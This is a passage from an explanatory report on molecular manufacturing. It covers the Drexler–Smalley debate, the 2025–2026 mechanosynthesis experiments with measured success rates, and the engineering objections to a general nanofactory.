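Smalley's last letter also contained a more general version of the finger argument. He wrote that molecules must follow a particular path through a "many-dimensional hyperspace" to give the right product, and that a robot arm can push in only a few directions. Each point in this hyperspace represents one possible arrangement of the atoms and has an energy. Twenty atoms need 60 numbers to fix their positions, so their hyperspace has 60 dimensions.

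The physicist Richard Jones, who himself doubted Drexler's programme, thought that this argument would also make ordinary chemistry impossible. In *Did Smalley deliver a killer blow to Drexlerian MNT?* on Soft Machines (MNT is molecular nanotechnology, another name for APM), he compares the energies in a reaction to a landscape, with the starting molecules in one valley, the products in another, and a mountain pass between them. Nothing guides the atoms in a flask, yet they nearly always cross by the lowest pass because every other route takes far more energy. Fixing one molecule to a surface and holding the other leaves fewer routes, which should make the problem easier.

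Jones also cites an experiment in which Hla and colleagues used the tip of a scanning tunnelling microscope to make biphenyl, a molecule of two joined carbon rings, from two molecules of iodobenzene. They prepared the fragments, moved them together and joined them. Jones adds that they worked at 20 degrees above absolute zero and had to drive the reaction with electrons from the tip, because pushing was not enough. Even so, Jones suspects that Smalley's argument would have ruled the reaction out.

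This disposes of the claim that a machine must steer all 60 dimensions. It does not show that mechanosynthesis would be reliable enough for a factory. Suppose that two molecules can react in a right way and a wrong way, and that the wrong way has to cross a pass higher by an energy ΔE. Other things being equal,

wrong products ÷ right products ≈ e^(−ΔE/kT)

where kT is the thermal energy used earlier to estimate how far an arm jiggles. A chemist who is happy with a 99% yield needs a gap of about 4.6 kT. A machine that performed a thousand steps at 99% each would make a flawless product about once in 23,000 attempts. To get down to one error in 10⁸ operations, which Drexler's minimal assembler could tolerate, the gap must be about 18 kT, and one error in 10¹⁵ takes about 35 kT. Such gaps are physically reasonable, since breaking a typical bond between two carbon atoms takes about 140 kT. But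 a designer would have to find one for every reaction the factory uses, and against every wrong route. Keeping stray molecules away removes many wrong routes, though not those open to the two molecules that the machine has deliberately pressed together.

Smalley's point about the range of workable reactions holds even though his other arguments fail. He wrote that he had never seen a convincing case that the list of conditions and products that work reliably with mechanosynthesis could be "anything but a very, very short list". Drexler claimed in his letter that "suitably chosen reactants" would react at megahertz rates as reliably as a computer switches, but he referred readers to *Nanosystems* without naming the reactants. The only specific reaction in the feature was the carbon-placing one, in the caption to an illustration. The Nanofactory Collaboration's set of 65 reaction sequences,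 completed in 2007, was a fuller answer, but it covered only diamond and graphene and came from calculations.

The length of that list matters more for chokepoints than whether assemblers are possible in theory, because it determines whether a fabricator could make what the suppliers withhold. Nobody could work out its length from either man's principles, so somebody would have to try the reactions one by one.

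### Where the two men agreed

Drexler and Smalley agreed on more than the tone of their exchange suggests. Drexler accepted that separate fingers for each atom could not work and that assemblers might be unable to make some products. He still proposed to start in solution and work up to dry machines. The first machines would form by self-assembly, in which molecules arrange themselves without a machine to place them. Smalley's wet, enzyme-like assembler is close to this first stage. They disagreed about whether engineers could ever progress from it to dry machines that build hard materials.

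Smalley accepted that enzyme-like tools could do precise chemistry. Foresight presented this as a concession forced by Drexler's open letter, but Smalley had told Pescovitz much the same six years earlier. He had not softened his "never" of 2001 either, and in his last letter he still insisted that nobody could build a working assembler on Drexler's principles.

For much of the rest of the debate, Smalley and Drexler were discussing different machines. Smalley kept returning to the self-replicating "nanobot" he had read about in *Engines of Creation*. Drexler had long since moved on to factories with fixed machinery, and he answered Smalley's questions about chemistry largely with systems engineering. Vague designs made it easier to argue about different machines. Steven Edwards complained in *The Nanotech Pioneers* (2006) that *Nanosystems* describes a manipulator arm of 4 million atoms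 without specifying which atoms they are or how to put them together.

### The quarrel over frightened children

The dispute over chemistry was also about public fear. In April 2000 Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, published an essay in *Wired* about the dangers of new technologies, including self-replicating machines. Michael Crichton's novel *Prey* (2002) brought the same fear to a larger audience. In the extreme version, known as grey goo, escaped replicators consume the living world. Smalley worried that such stories would cost nanotechnology its public support. According to the Foresight Institute's *Richard Smalley derides concept of nanobots*, he dismissed nanobots as "an impossible, childish fantasy" in a US government report on nanotechnology's effects on society.

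Smalley ended the 2003 exchange by describing children's fears about nanotechnology. Before he spoke to about 700 school students near Houston, hundreds of them had written essays on the topic, and he read the best 30. Nearly half assumed that self-replicating nanobots were possible, and most of the writers were deeply worried. "You and people around you have scared our children," he told Drexler. Drexler had argued in April that false reassurance would eventually produce a backlash, and that the potential for abuse made vigorous research by the United States and its allies more urgent.

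None of this bears on whether mechanosynthesis works, because how frightening a machine is doesn't determine whether it can be built. As Freitas and Merkle observe, the finger arguments are objections to mechanosynthesis, not to replication in particular, so if they succeeded they would rule out both a swarm of replicators and a stationary factory that never copied itself.

Foresight maintained that a desktop factory does not need free-roaming replicators. It said that people would have to build dangerous replicators deliberately and would have little practical reason to do so, and that weapons are a more realistic worry. The threat to chokepoints does not depend on grey goo either, since a stationary machine would bypass suppliers just as well.

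### Reception and funding

Commentators disliked the tone. *The New York Times* compared the exchange to a *Saturday Night Live* sketch in which two people trade insults while pretending to debate politics. *The New Atlantis* concluded that the exchange had settled nothing and that Smalley had given up scientific reasoning for an emotional appeal. Kurzweil, a futurist already enthusiastic about nanotechnology, sided with Drexler in *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly*.

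Readers of the chemists' magazine responded in January 2004 with eight letters, collected in *Drexler and Smalley* (Appelman, Phoenix and colleagues, 2004). Merkle counted five that supported molecular manufacturing, one that clearly opposed it and two that seemed sceptical (Foresight Institute, *Letters about Drexler/Smalley debate*). This tally is poor evidence of what chemists thought, because Merkle was a party to the dispute and one of the letter writers, Phoenix, had published a nanofactory design the year before.

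The opinions of sceptics who rejected Smalley's reasoning count for more. Jones wrote on Soft Machines that Smalley had not delivered the decisive refutation his side hoped for, though rational grounds for doubt remained. He mentioned a class at the University of Pennsylvania in which an overwhelming majority of students thought Drexler had won. Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham, also doubted that molecular manufacturing could work for arbitrary materials. IEEE Spectrum's *Research on Molecular Mechanosynthesis is Progressing Slowly* quotes his view that Smalley raised other important criticisms but "misunderstood key aspects of mechanosynthesis".

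Drexler did worse in Congress than in his argument with Smalley. A version of the 2003 bill that funded US nanotechnology research called for a study of whether molecular manufacturing was feasible. Late in the process, Congress changed the subject to "molecular self-assembly". The New Atlantis pointed out that this made the study useless as a test of Drexler's ideas, because chemists had already achieved self-assembly. An official of the NanoBusiness Alliance, a trade group, admitted to a reporter that the group had asked Senator John McCain's staff to remove the original study. The group's president, Mark Modzelewski, said that neither scientists nor Congress were interested in "Drexler's futuristic sci-fi notions", according to Foresight Institute's *NanoBusiness Alliance spokesman attacks MNT*.

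The exchange in the magazine can hardly have caused the change, because the House of Representatives was already debating the bill on 20 November, eleven days before the exchange was published. Smalley's earlier statements may have helped, but the only lobbying anyone admitted to came from industry. Federal spending on nanotechnology was due to pass $1 billion a year by 2008. Foresight complained that none of the government's money had gone directly to molecular manufacturing, and Freitas and Merkle blamed claims of impossibility for holding back research and teaching. They had an interest in saying so, but a young chemist choosing a field would have noticed that Smalley's side had the Nobel Prize and the grants.

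The lack of money also made it harder to answer Smalley's best question. At a debate in Nottingham in 2005, Moriarty pointed out that nobody had yet performed the most basic step of diamond mechanosynthesis, pulling a single hydrogen atom off a diamond surface with a tip. He then applied for and received funding to attempt such experiments himself.

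## What has been built atom by atom so far?

In December 2025, scientists at a Canadian company, CBN Nano Technologies, reported pulling single hydrogen atoms off a silicon crystal by mechanical motion alone. This was close to the step that Moriarty had found missing 20 years earlier, although the crystal was silicon and not diamond. By June 2026 they had also placed carbon atoms where they wanted them and pulled out silicon atoms.

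Moving atoms about is much older. A scanning tunnelling microscope holds a sharp tip just above a surface and measures the small electric current that crosses the gap. *Tip-Based Nanofabrication for Scalable Manufacturing* starts its history in 1990, when Eigler and Schweizer of IBM used such a tip to pull xenon atoms across a metal surface. Xenon barely sticks to metal, so they had no strong bonds to make or break. Soon afterwards, researchers at IBM and the University of Illinois used a tip to knock single hydrogen atoms off hydrogen-coated silicon. Engineers now use this method to draw patterns of bare spots, then let in a gas that reacts only there. They have made transistors around a single atom this way. The method works with few elements, and errors accumulate. *Lithography for robust and editable atomic-scale silicon devices and memories* cites work that controlled about 8,000 atomic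 sites, but attributes slow progress towards devices to the difficulty of making large structures without errors.

In the 2000s, researchers in Japan moved single atoms without using an electric current. *Mechanical Atom Manipulation and Artificial Nanostructuring at Low Temperature* (Oyabu, Custance and colleagues, 2006) describes using an atomic force microscope, which senses the force between its tip and a surface, to remove a chosen atom from a semiconductor and to drop a single atom into a chosen gap. Two years later, a team swapped silicon atoms on a tip for tin atoms in a surface, and wrote the symbol "Si" with 12 of the silicon atoms. According to Foresight Institute's *Mechanosynthesis with AFM as a step toward advanced nanotechnology*, this was about ten times faster than earlier methods that moved atoms sideways. NIMS (2008), a Japanese materials institute, reported that the swaps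 also worked on other semiconductors. But a swap replaces one atom in a surface with another, so it cannot build upwards.

### How the inverted microscope works

A microscopist usually doesn't know exactly which atoms are at the end of the tip, and they can change during an experiment. This is a much bigger problem for chemistry than for imaging, because in chemistry the tip is one of the reacting substances.

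Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025), in *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*, solved this by swapping the roles of tip and sample. They scattered identical, upright molecules over a flat silicon surface and replaced the sharp tip with a blunt silicon chip. As the chip passes overhead, each molecule acts as a tiny tip and produces an image of the chip. The chip is therefore both what they image and what they build on. The University of California, Los Angeles, had begun a project based on a similar idea in July 2018, in which a fixed molecule would pull unwanted atoms off a moving tip. The US Department of Energy's *A Radical Tool for 3D Atomically Precise Sculpting* describes that project and adds that mechanosynthesis had until then made only two-dimensional structures.

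CBN's chip is 3 millimetres square and carries a pyramid about a fifth of a millimetre tall. Heating at 1,200 °C for five minutes cleans the top of the pyramid and leaves a flat crystal terrace tens of nanometres across. Each molecule, which the company calls a tool, has a rigid cage of nine carbon atoms and one germanium atom, arranged like a fragment of diamond. Three legs attach the cage to the surface. Two more carbon atoms stick up from the germanium, capped by an iodine atom that stops them from reacting too early.

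Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, place a pair of carbon atoms as follows:

1. They cool the microscope to 4 K, four degrees above absolute zero, in an extremely good vacuum. They then choose a tool whose image shows that it is standing upright.
2. The chip has a coating of hydrogen. Voltage pulses remove two hydrogen atoms at the chosen site, leaving two silicon atoms with a spare bond each.
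3. At a safe distance from the site, they raise the voltage until the iodine cap comes off. The tool's image changes when this happens.
4. They line the tool up with the site, set the voltage to zero and switch off the automatic height control.
5. They bring the two surfaces together and draw them apart again, going 50 picometres deeper each time, which is less than half the length of the carbon pair. After each approach they take an image.
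6. At some depth the outer carbon atom bonds to the chip. As the surfaces separate, the bond between carbon and germanium breaks. The pair stays behind and folds over to bond with the other bare silicon atom.
7. They move the chip over an unused tool and take a fresh image of what they have made.

Voltage prepares the site and uncaps the tool, but motion alone transfers the carbon. Hla and colleagues had needed electrons from the tip to join their two carbon rings.

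### Hydrogen, carbon and silicon

Barrera and colleagues began with the simplest operation, taking a hydrogen atom from silicon. An uncapped tool binds hydrogen more strongly than silicon does, by about 2 electronvolts (the usual unit for the energy of single bonds). At a distance, the hydrogen stays on the silicon because there is far too little heat at 4.4 K to get it over a barrier of about 1.2 electronvolts. According to their calculations, the barrier shrinks as the surfaces approach and finally vanishes. The tool took the hydrogen atom in 27 of 28 trials. With so few trials, the true success rate could be from about 82% to 99%.

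Adding material is harder than removing it because the tool has to release the material. Cowie and colleagues built a small pattern in four steps. They placed two pairs of carbon atoms side by side, one at a time, then added another pair to each to make two chains of four atoms. They repeated every step many times and counted the results. *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's work on bare silicon, where it also tested a tool for removing silicon atoms.

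| Operation | Temperature | Successes | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove a hydrogen atom | 4.4 K | 27 of 28 (96%) | Barrera and colleagues |
| Place a carbon pair at a prepared site | 4 K | 184 of 197 (93%) | Cowie and colleagues |
| Place another pair beside it | 4 K | 71 of 73 (97%) | Cowie and colleagues |
| Extend one pair to four carbon atoms | 4 K | 45 of 49 (92%) | Cowie and colleagues |
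| Extend the neighbouring pair | 4 K | 27 of 32 (84%) | Cowie and colleagues |
| Place a carbon pair on bare silicon | 4 K | 107 of 197 (54%) | Blue and colleagues |
| Remove a silicon atom with a redesigned tool | 4 K | 63 of 63 | Blue and colleagues |
| Remove a silicon atom with a redesigned tool | 77 K | 100 of 100 | Blue and colleagues |

The largest carbon pattern is an X of nine pairs, or 18 atoms. The pairs sit separately on the silicon, and the longest continuous piece of carbon is the four-atom chain. At 4 K, the pairs stayed unchanged for days to weeks and the chains for days. Of the 351 attempts in the four-step sequence, 24 failed. In nine of those failures, the tool pulled a hydrogen atom off the chip instead of leaving its carbon.

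The scientists infer which atoms are in a bright or dark patch of an image from how the patch looks, how the tool has changed and what simulations predict, because no instrument in the experiment identifies the atoms directly. *Electron-Induced Formation of C2 on Si(100) from Acetylene and Ethylene* (MacLean, Savoie and colleagues, 2026) provides a further check for the carbon pairs. It reports making the same structure on bare silicon by a different method, using electrons to strip the hydrogen from acetylene. The four-carbon chain is less certain because nobody had reported it before. Its simulated image also has a feature that the real one lacks, which Cowie and colleagues attribute to limited resolution.

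Blue and colleagues made the biggest improvement by changing the tool. On bare silicon, the original tool sometimes left its carbon and sometimes pulled out a silicon atom, so they could make planned arrangements of no more than about five operations. They replaced the tool's germanium atom with carbon, which holds the carbon pair more tightly, and shortened the legs. The new tool removed silicon in all 163 attempts and never left its carbon behind, so its error rate is probably below 2%, though that is still far from zero.

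Those counts record which reaction took place, not whether every site ended up as planned. Removing one silicon atom sometimes knocked loose a neighbour, which stayed on the surface. The scientists could then pick up the stray atom with another tool, a simple kind of error correction. They also cut an L-shaped trench by removing about ten atoms in sequence.

The company has since also reported transferring carbon pairs with one or two hydrogen atoms attached. Rohe (2026) described this work at a Canadian physics congress in June 2026, in *Additive Mechanosynthesis of C2H Moieties on Si(100):H Using Inverted-Mode STM*. The team could not distinguish the possible products from images, so it identified them by converting them into one another with further reactions. This method is slower than imaging but uses the same equipment.

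### What experiment says about Smalley's objections

Smalley's "fat fingers" and "sticky fingers" arguments fail in these experiments. A tool with a single reactive end formed the intended bond without separate control of the neighbouring atoms, then let go. It worked in a vacuum, with no enzyme or liquid, which contradicts the last claim Smalley made in 2003. Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis*, an article in a cryonics newsletter sympathetic to the field, concludes that fat and sticky fingers are design problems in these limited systems rather than fundamental prohibitions.

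The original tool often failed to leave its carbon on bare silicon, roughly as Smalley had predicted. Coating the silicon with hydrogen and opening two bonds at the right spot raised the success rate from 54% to 93%. The designer therefore has to prepare the workpiece as well as the tool, and a factory would need to do this for every kind of site in every product.

The experiments also show how far designers can trust their calculations. In a simple model, Cowie and colleagues found that the bond holding the carbon to the tool was about 1% stronger than the new bond to the chip. This implies that the carbon should usually go back with the tool, but in the laboratory it usually stayed on the chip. The difference is too small for the model to reliably predict the outcome, and Cowie and colleagues treat the two bonds as nearly equal. The Nanofactory Collaboration's calculated reactions for diamond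 would therefore need laboratory tests wherever they depend on such a small difference in bond strength.

Damian Allis, a principal scientist at CBN, makes a stronger claim than Biostasis. According to the biography in *Frontiers of Longevity Science*, on his website Somewhereville, the company's work in 2026 resolved a debate of more than three decades about feasibility. The work did resolve part of it, by showing that a machine can repeatedly control where a strong chemical bond forms by positioning the reactants. Smalley's better objection was that very few reactions would work reliably this way, and so far that is true. The company can remove hydrogen and silicon, place carbon pairs with or without hydrogen, and join two pairs into a chain. It has done all of this on one face of one crystal. It has not reported a diamond surface, a ring of carbon atoms or a solid block of any size.

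Few people outside the company have commented, and those who have tend to be people who already liked the idea. Posch (2026), in *Mechanosynthesis Of Atomic Carbon Structures Using Inverted-Mode STM*, a short article on the technology site Hackaday, calls the carbon work another step towards advanced nanotechnology but not yet a molecular assembler. It would be better evidence if a second laboratory repeated the work. That may be difficult because CBN has filed patents and treats the data behind the silicon paper as its intellectual property, although it will consider reasonable academic requests.

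### The distance to a factory

A kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²⁵ atoms, and the largest pattern contains 18. If one tool placed a carbon pair every second, which is much faster than a routine that stops for an image after each approach, it would take about 60 million times the age of the universe to place a kilogram. Doing it in an hour would take about 7 × 10²¹ tools working at that speed simultaneously. The nanofactory designs assume enormous numbers of machines, each about a million times faster than this.

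Reliability is a harder problem to solve by adding machines. If each placement succeeds 93% of the time and nobody repairs the failures, the chance of placing nine pairs correctly is:

0.93⁹ ≈ 0.52

An 18-atom pattern would therefore succeed about half the time. The four-step pattern would succeed about 70% of the time, using the measured rate for each step. The chance of completing a hundred placements without error is about one in 1,400, and for a thousand it is practically zero. Reaching the one error in 10⁸ that Drexler's minimal assembler could tolerate would require catching and repairing all but about one in seven million failures, or greatly improving the reactions themselves.

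Cooling the equipment further would not bring such an improvement. By the earlier formula, limiting thermal errors to one in 10⁸ requires an energy gap between right and wrong reactions of about 0.47 electronvolts at room temperature but only 0.006 at 4 K. Heat causes so few errors at 4 K that most of the failures must have other causes. Cowie and colleagues suggest that tools took hydrogen atoms by mistake because the tool bent sideways, the aim was slightly off, or the hydrogen passed through the barrier by quantum tunnelling. A factory at room temperature would have both these errors and thermal ones. The silicon results are encouraging because that tool worked as well at 77 K, the temperature of liquid nitrogen, as at 4 K.

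Each tool also delivers its carbon only once. A molecule of the original tool has 49 atoms and deposits two of them. At that rate, depositing a kilogram of carbon would use up about 20 kilograms of tools, including roughly 3 kilograms of germanium, a metal that few countries refine. A nanofactory is supposed to reload its tools, but Biostasis lists reloading among the things that nobody has yet shown. The redesigned tool contains no germanium, but it doesn't release its carbon.

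The tools don't make other tools either. Chemists make them in flasks, and they land on the surface at random. People also make the chips, the vacuum chambers and the microscope. The system makes none of its own parts, so its closure is zero. Automation might reduce the labour. According to AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026), researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States have developed an AI system that can manipulate individual molecules. Such a system could run more experiments and find better ways of approaching a site, but each new reaction would still need a suitable tool.

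This work has taken a large team many years. Allis joined a firm called Nanofactory Corporation in 2008, and Canadian Bank Note Company, which prints currency and passports, bought it in 2017. In 2019 the Canadian government promised 40 million Canadian dollars towards a project costing 220 million (Government of Canada, 2019, *Minister Bains announces investment that will position Canada as global leader*). The project aimed to be the first to manufacture with atomic precision on a commercial scale, starting with security features that forgers could not copy. *Canadian Bank Note Company poised for further diversification* (Henderson, 2019) gives the planned length as five years. Seven years after the announcement, the longest carbon chain built has four atoms. The hydrogen paper alone has 60 authors, including Freitas and Merkle, who had spent decades on the theory.

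So the first steps were too hard for a group of amateurs but within reach of a medium-sized company with a government grant. Later teams could move faster because the hydrogen paper explains how to make the chips and describes the microscope method in detail. The company presents the technique more modestly than it did in its 2019 announcement. In *A Mechanosynthesis Platform for Atomically Precise Fabrication*, Mathieu Durand, its director of engineering, calls it a complement to existing ways of patterning surfaces. Electronics and quantum devices, where a few well-placed atoms can be valuable, are much more plausible early products than anything sold by the kilogram.

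### Proteins and DNA

Drexler's original route starts in water, and its products are already far larger. In 2006 Paul Rothemund of the California Institute of Technology folded a long strand of DNA into chosen flat shapes about 100 nanometres across, using some 200 short strands to hold the folds in place. Each shape has several hundred thousand atoms, and because the strands assemble themselves, billions of copies form together in a test tube. In 2010 chemists built an assembly line from DNA, in which a walking molecule collected gold particles from three stations. Protein design, which Drexler proposed in 1981, has also advanced. David Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it, and Baker's group has designed proteins that fit together like axles and rotors. These methods largely avoid the problem of numbers that CBN faces. But their products are soft, most need water, and they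 usually hold things in place only to within a nanometre or so, several times the distance between neighbouring atoms in diamond. Nobody has yet used a machine made of protein or DNA to build a stiff, dry solid one reaction at a time, the step that would connect this route to a nanofactory.

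## Why do many researchers still doubt that a general molecular factory will come soon?

Few scientists who have looked closely at the nanofactory now say it would break a law of physics. The five specialists Open Philanthropy interviewed for its 2015 review generally found it plausible that some form of APM was possible in principle, though the other three were more sceptical than Drexler and Phoenix, who were among the five. According to Foresight Institute's *What kind of nanomachines will advanced nanotechnology use?*, Jones, the physicist who rebutted Smalley's last argument, accepts that Drexler's stiff machines are at least theoretically feasible but denies that they are a practical path. The Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, was harsher in 2004, reporting that it had seen no evidence in the peer-reviewed literature that such machines were possible. Open Philanthropy found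 that only two pages of that report dealt with the subject, and that they relied on the Drexler–Smalley letters, one paper by Phoenix and Drexler, and one chemist's opinion.

Most of the remaining doubts are about engineering and time. A machine that is physically possible can still jam, overheat or contaminate itself, and even a workable one might take a century to develop. The molecular route will never threaten chokepoints if the engineering fails, but slow development would only delay the threat and give governments longer to prepare.

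### Parts that change shape

Soon after debating advocates of molecular manufacturing in Nottingham in 2005, Jones listed the engineering problems that worried him most in *Six challenges for molecular nanotechnology* (Soft Machines). Freitas and Merkle answered with a much longer list, *Remaining Technical Challenges for Achieving Positional Diamondoid Molecular Manufacturing and Diamondoid Nanofactories* (Nanofactory Collaboration), which they last revised in 2024. They accepted most of Jones's points and turned them into research tasks.

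Jones's first objection was that real surfaces very rarely behave as the designers' simple models predict. Some small diamond clusters, for instance, have an outer layer of carbon that resembles graphite. An atom at a bare surface lacks some of the neighbours it would have inside a crystal, so it often shifts and bonds with the atom next to it, which physicists call surface reconstruction. A nanofactory's gears and bearings might contain 10,000 atoms or fewer, many of them at or near a surface, and some designs also bend bonds well away from their natural angles. The designers' software assumed that a part would be stable if every atom had the right number of bonds and no bond was badly distorted.

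A part doesn't have to be in its most stable form, provided that it cannot easily leave the form it has. Escape means crossing an energy barrier E, and a common rough estimate is

escapes per second ≈ 10¹³ × e^(−E/kT)

where 10¹³ is about how many times an atom vibrates each second. At room temperature, a part needs a barrier of about 1.2 electronvolts to last a year on average. This is only a third of the energy of a typical bond between carbon atoms, so there should be plenty of suitable parts. But the estimate is very sensitive to heat. If the same part ran 100 degrees hotter, it would last about four minutes.

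Freitas and Merkle concede that only a very small subset of bare surfaces keep their shape, the best-known being one face of diamond. Where the atoms on other surfaces rearrange, designers might undo the change by adding hydrogen, or ignore it if it does no harm, such as in the handle of a tool. Both approaches are reasonable, but designers would have to check each part separately, and some useful shapes would probably fail.

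### Friction and wobble

Jones worries about heat from friction. A factory packed with tiny machinery has an enormous area of sliding surface, so even slight friction could warm its parts enough to make them rearrange. Clean diamond surfaces should slide easily by everyday standards, but where Jones could compare the friction estimates in *Nanosystems* with detailed simulations, the estimates were much too low. Freitas and Merkle point to later experiments in which layers of graphite slid over each other with extremely little friction when their atoms did not line up. They think designers could keep more than 99% of a machine's energy in the intended motion, but nobody has built such a machine and measured it.

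Thermal motion is also a bigger problem for a whole machine than for one arm. The diamond rod described earlier had a typical error of 0.013 nanometres at its tip, on the assumption that its base stayed still. In a factory the base is another small part, which jiggles too. Ten such parts mounted one on another, each with an independent error of that size, would give a combined error of

0.013 × √10 ≈ 0.041 nanometres

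or more than a quarter of the distance between neighbouring carbon atoms. Jones noted that *Nanosystems* applied its theory of thermal motion to only one engineering design, a positioning arm, and that simulations of other machines pinned some of their atoms in place. Freitas and Merkle agree that an accurate tip is necessary and perhaps not sufficient, and call for simulations in which the mountings move as well.

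The motor combines these problems. In Drexler's design, electrons jump across a tiny gap to charge the rotor, and the current typically changes about tenfold for every 0.1 nanometre change in the gap's width. The motor therefore has to keep the gap almost constant while its parts jiggle. Jones complained that *Nanosystems* only outlined the motor without specifying its materials, and that any metal in it would probably have unstable surfaces. Freitas and Merkle suggest conducting forms of carbon instead, but they still list a detailed motor design as future work.

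### Keeping the inside clean

Freitas and Merkle estimate that, in the best vacuum laboratories typically achieve, a stray molecule might hit and spoil a tool's exposed reactive end after about 1,000 seconds. They propose working inside very small boxes, because at the same pressure a box of 10,000 cubic micrometres contains less than one stray molecule on average.

But a factory has to take in feedstock and let out products, and in Jones's experience with vacuum equipment, the openings cause all the trouble. To make a kilogram of diamond an hour from acetylene, a nanofactory would have to take in about 2.5 × 10²⁵ molecules an hour. If one in a billion were a contaminant, 2.5 × 10¹⁶ contaminants would enter every hour.

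Drexler's cascade of receptors is meant to prevent this, and the arithmetic supports the design. If 1% of the incoming molecules are impurities and each stage lets through one impurity in a thousand, fewer than one an hour would get past eight stages. But Jones doubted that anyone could build the stages. The main evidence that they can work is the pumps in the membranes of living cells, and Jones argued that those pumps work only because they are flexible. A calcium pump can also let through an occasional sodium ion with little harm to the cell, whereas a nanofactory must keep out water and oxygen almost perfectly. Jones and the Nanofactory Collaboration both want the next step to be an atom-by-atom design for a stiff pump that admits only one chosen kind of molecule.

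Jones's last challenge was how to get started. Drexler wants to begin with soft machines in water and end with hard ones in a vacuum, and Jones could not see how anyone would cross between two incompatible environments. Drexler told Open Philanthropy in 2015 that engineers could make the change gradually, by introducing mechanical transport while everything was still in solution and then using less and less solvent. But he had not written much about this transition, which is the least detailed part of the programme.

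In a comment under the post, Jones imagined refereeing a $50 million proposal to develop the technology. He would have turned it down, awarded $2 million for preliminary studies of these problems, and asked the applicants to come back in two years. According to the Foresight Institute, nobody made a substantial effort to resolve the problems after 2008.

### Moriarty and Phoenix on the first tool

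Philip Moriarty knew the practical side of the problem from years of moving single molecules with scanning probe microscopes. Soft Machines' *Is mechanosynthesis feasible?* reports that in December 2004 he sent Phoenix an eight-page critique of a plan by Freitas for making the first diamond-building tool. Moriarty and Phoenix's correspondence eventually ran to 56 pages.

Freitas wanted to grow a diamond crystal from a tool molecule and use the crystal as a handle. The crystal had to grow as an upside-down pyramid with the molecule at its point. Moriarty thought it probably would not grow that way, and pointed out that the experiments Phoenix had cited in support had grown diamond crystals but no upside-down pyramids. Phoenix replied that Freitas had a second method, which was to lower a broken microscope tip onto the molecule, let them bond, and pluck the molecule off. Moriarty answered that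 Freitas himself called the result an inferior tool, because nobody could properly control the position, angle or number of the molecules that stuck to the tip.

The two sides also disagreed about what counts as an answer. Moriarty had asked Drexler about a drawing in *Nanosystems* in which two tools approach one hydrogen atom from different directions. Moriarty said that even tips with a radius of one nanometre would get in each other's way. According to Moriarty, Drexler replied that designers could choose another reaction if that one failed. A defender on Soft Machines added that the drawing showed a mature technology, so the bluntness of present-day tips was not evidence against it.

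This defence is fair as far as the drawing goes, and one failed reaction does not defeat the whole programme. The designers can save the nanofactory by discarding options that fail, but Jones observed that every option they discard takes them further from a machine that can make any chemically stable arrangement of atoms.

Events have since given both sides some support. The tools in CBN Nano Technologies' inverted microscope need no handle, so a different approach did work, though only on silicon. Moriarty also warned in 2005 that a single successful cycle would not "open the flood gates", because *Nanosystems* contains no strategy for getting from a first machine that works in a vacuum to the later stages.

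### Diamond in the laboratory

Moriarty gave up his own attempt on diamond after ten months, according to *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* (titotal, 2023), an essay by a pseudonymous computational physicist who wrote to ask him what had happened. The title refers to AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's scenario of a hostile AI killing everyone with tiny diamond-like machines. Apparently only one group had ever imaged the atoms on the relevant diamond surface. Without an image, an experimenter cannot tell whether a reaction has worked. Moriarty's team turned to silicon and made an atomic switch that a microscope tip could flip by mechanical force.

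In the same essay, titotal works through Freitas and Merkle's calculations for a tool that holds a pair of carbon atoms between diamond-like cages. If two of these tools met end to end, they would fuse. If one touched another's side, it would pull off hydrogen and be ruined. The tool could easily place the carbon on diamond, but pulling the tool away took less energy if the carbon came with it than if the carbon stayed behind. In simulations, a version of the tool with germanium atoms failed four times in five. A later paper reported that this version succeeded every time in a more advanced simulation, but titotal found that result hard to believe.

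The essay calls the field fairly dead and says that placing one pair of carbon atoms had turned out to be too hard. The 2026 experiments have made both statements out of date. CBN's original tool also held a carbon pair on germanium, and it succeeded 54% of the time on bare silicon and 93% on hydrogen-coated silicon. These results fall between those of the pessimistic and optimistic simulations, although the tool and surface both differ from those in the calculation. CBN's iodine caps are one way to prevent tools from fusing, but a factory would have to keep vast numbers of uncapped tools apart while they worked side by side.

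These are roughly the kind of results that the National Research Council had asked for in 2006. Its committee pointed out that modelling can show that a tool would be stable without showing how to make it. To produce large objects, a factory would need a very low error rate, very high speed and near-perfect energy efficiency at the same time. The committee wanted advocates to define basic experimental steps and proof-of-principle studies, and Freitas and Merkle offer their list of challenges as a direct response. Researchers have now completed some of the early experiments on the list, though not on the diamond surface it prefers. They have removed a hydrogen atom by mechanical force alone, placed a carbon pair, and carried out two reactions close together. Nobody has reported building a substantial three-dimensional structure or running many tools in parallel, which are among the next experiments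 on the list.

### Chips, magnets, drugs and food

A machine that made excellent diamond gears would still not be a general-purpose fabricator. In an interview quoted by IEEE Spectrum, Moriarty called Drexler's choice of materials in *Nanosystems* "careful and clever", but said he had never understood why people then extended the method to practically every element. He had earlier told readers of Soft Machines that even within carbon chemistry, adding a single atom requires a radically different tool and reaction from adding a pair.

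Jones put the same objection in terms of software. A design file is useful only if the factory has low-level steps to carry it out: expose a site, fetch a building block, bond it there, and cover the site again. In a later Soft Machines post, he argued that the physics of surfaces limits which steps exist, and therefore which materials a designer can choose. Christine Peterson of the Foresight Institute replied in *MNT-Soft Machines debate continues* that the choice of materials depends on the stage of development and would surely be very constrained at first.

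Diamond-like solids suit mechanical assembly better than most other products do because their atoms each form a few strong bonds in fixed directions and then stay in place.

| Product | What a factory for stiff carbon parts would still need |
|---|---|
| Computer chips | Tools and reactions for conductors, semiconductors and insulators; feedstock for every added element; a tested circuit design in the new materials |
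| Strong permanent magnets | Magnetic elements such as iron, and usually a rare earth; a way to build crystals of metal atoms, which bond in no fixed direction and can wander across a surface |
| Drugs | Reactions for oxygen, nitrogen and sometimes other elements; a way to hold a floppy molecule and then release it intact; about 10²¹ identical molecules for one aspirin tablet |
| Food | Water, salts, fats, sugars and a great many proteins, nearly all soft or liquid at room temperature; a way to arrange them so that people can digest and will eat the result |

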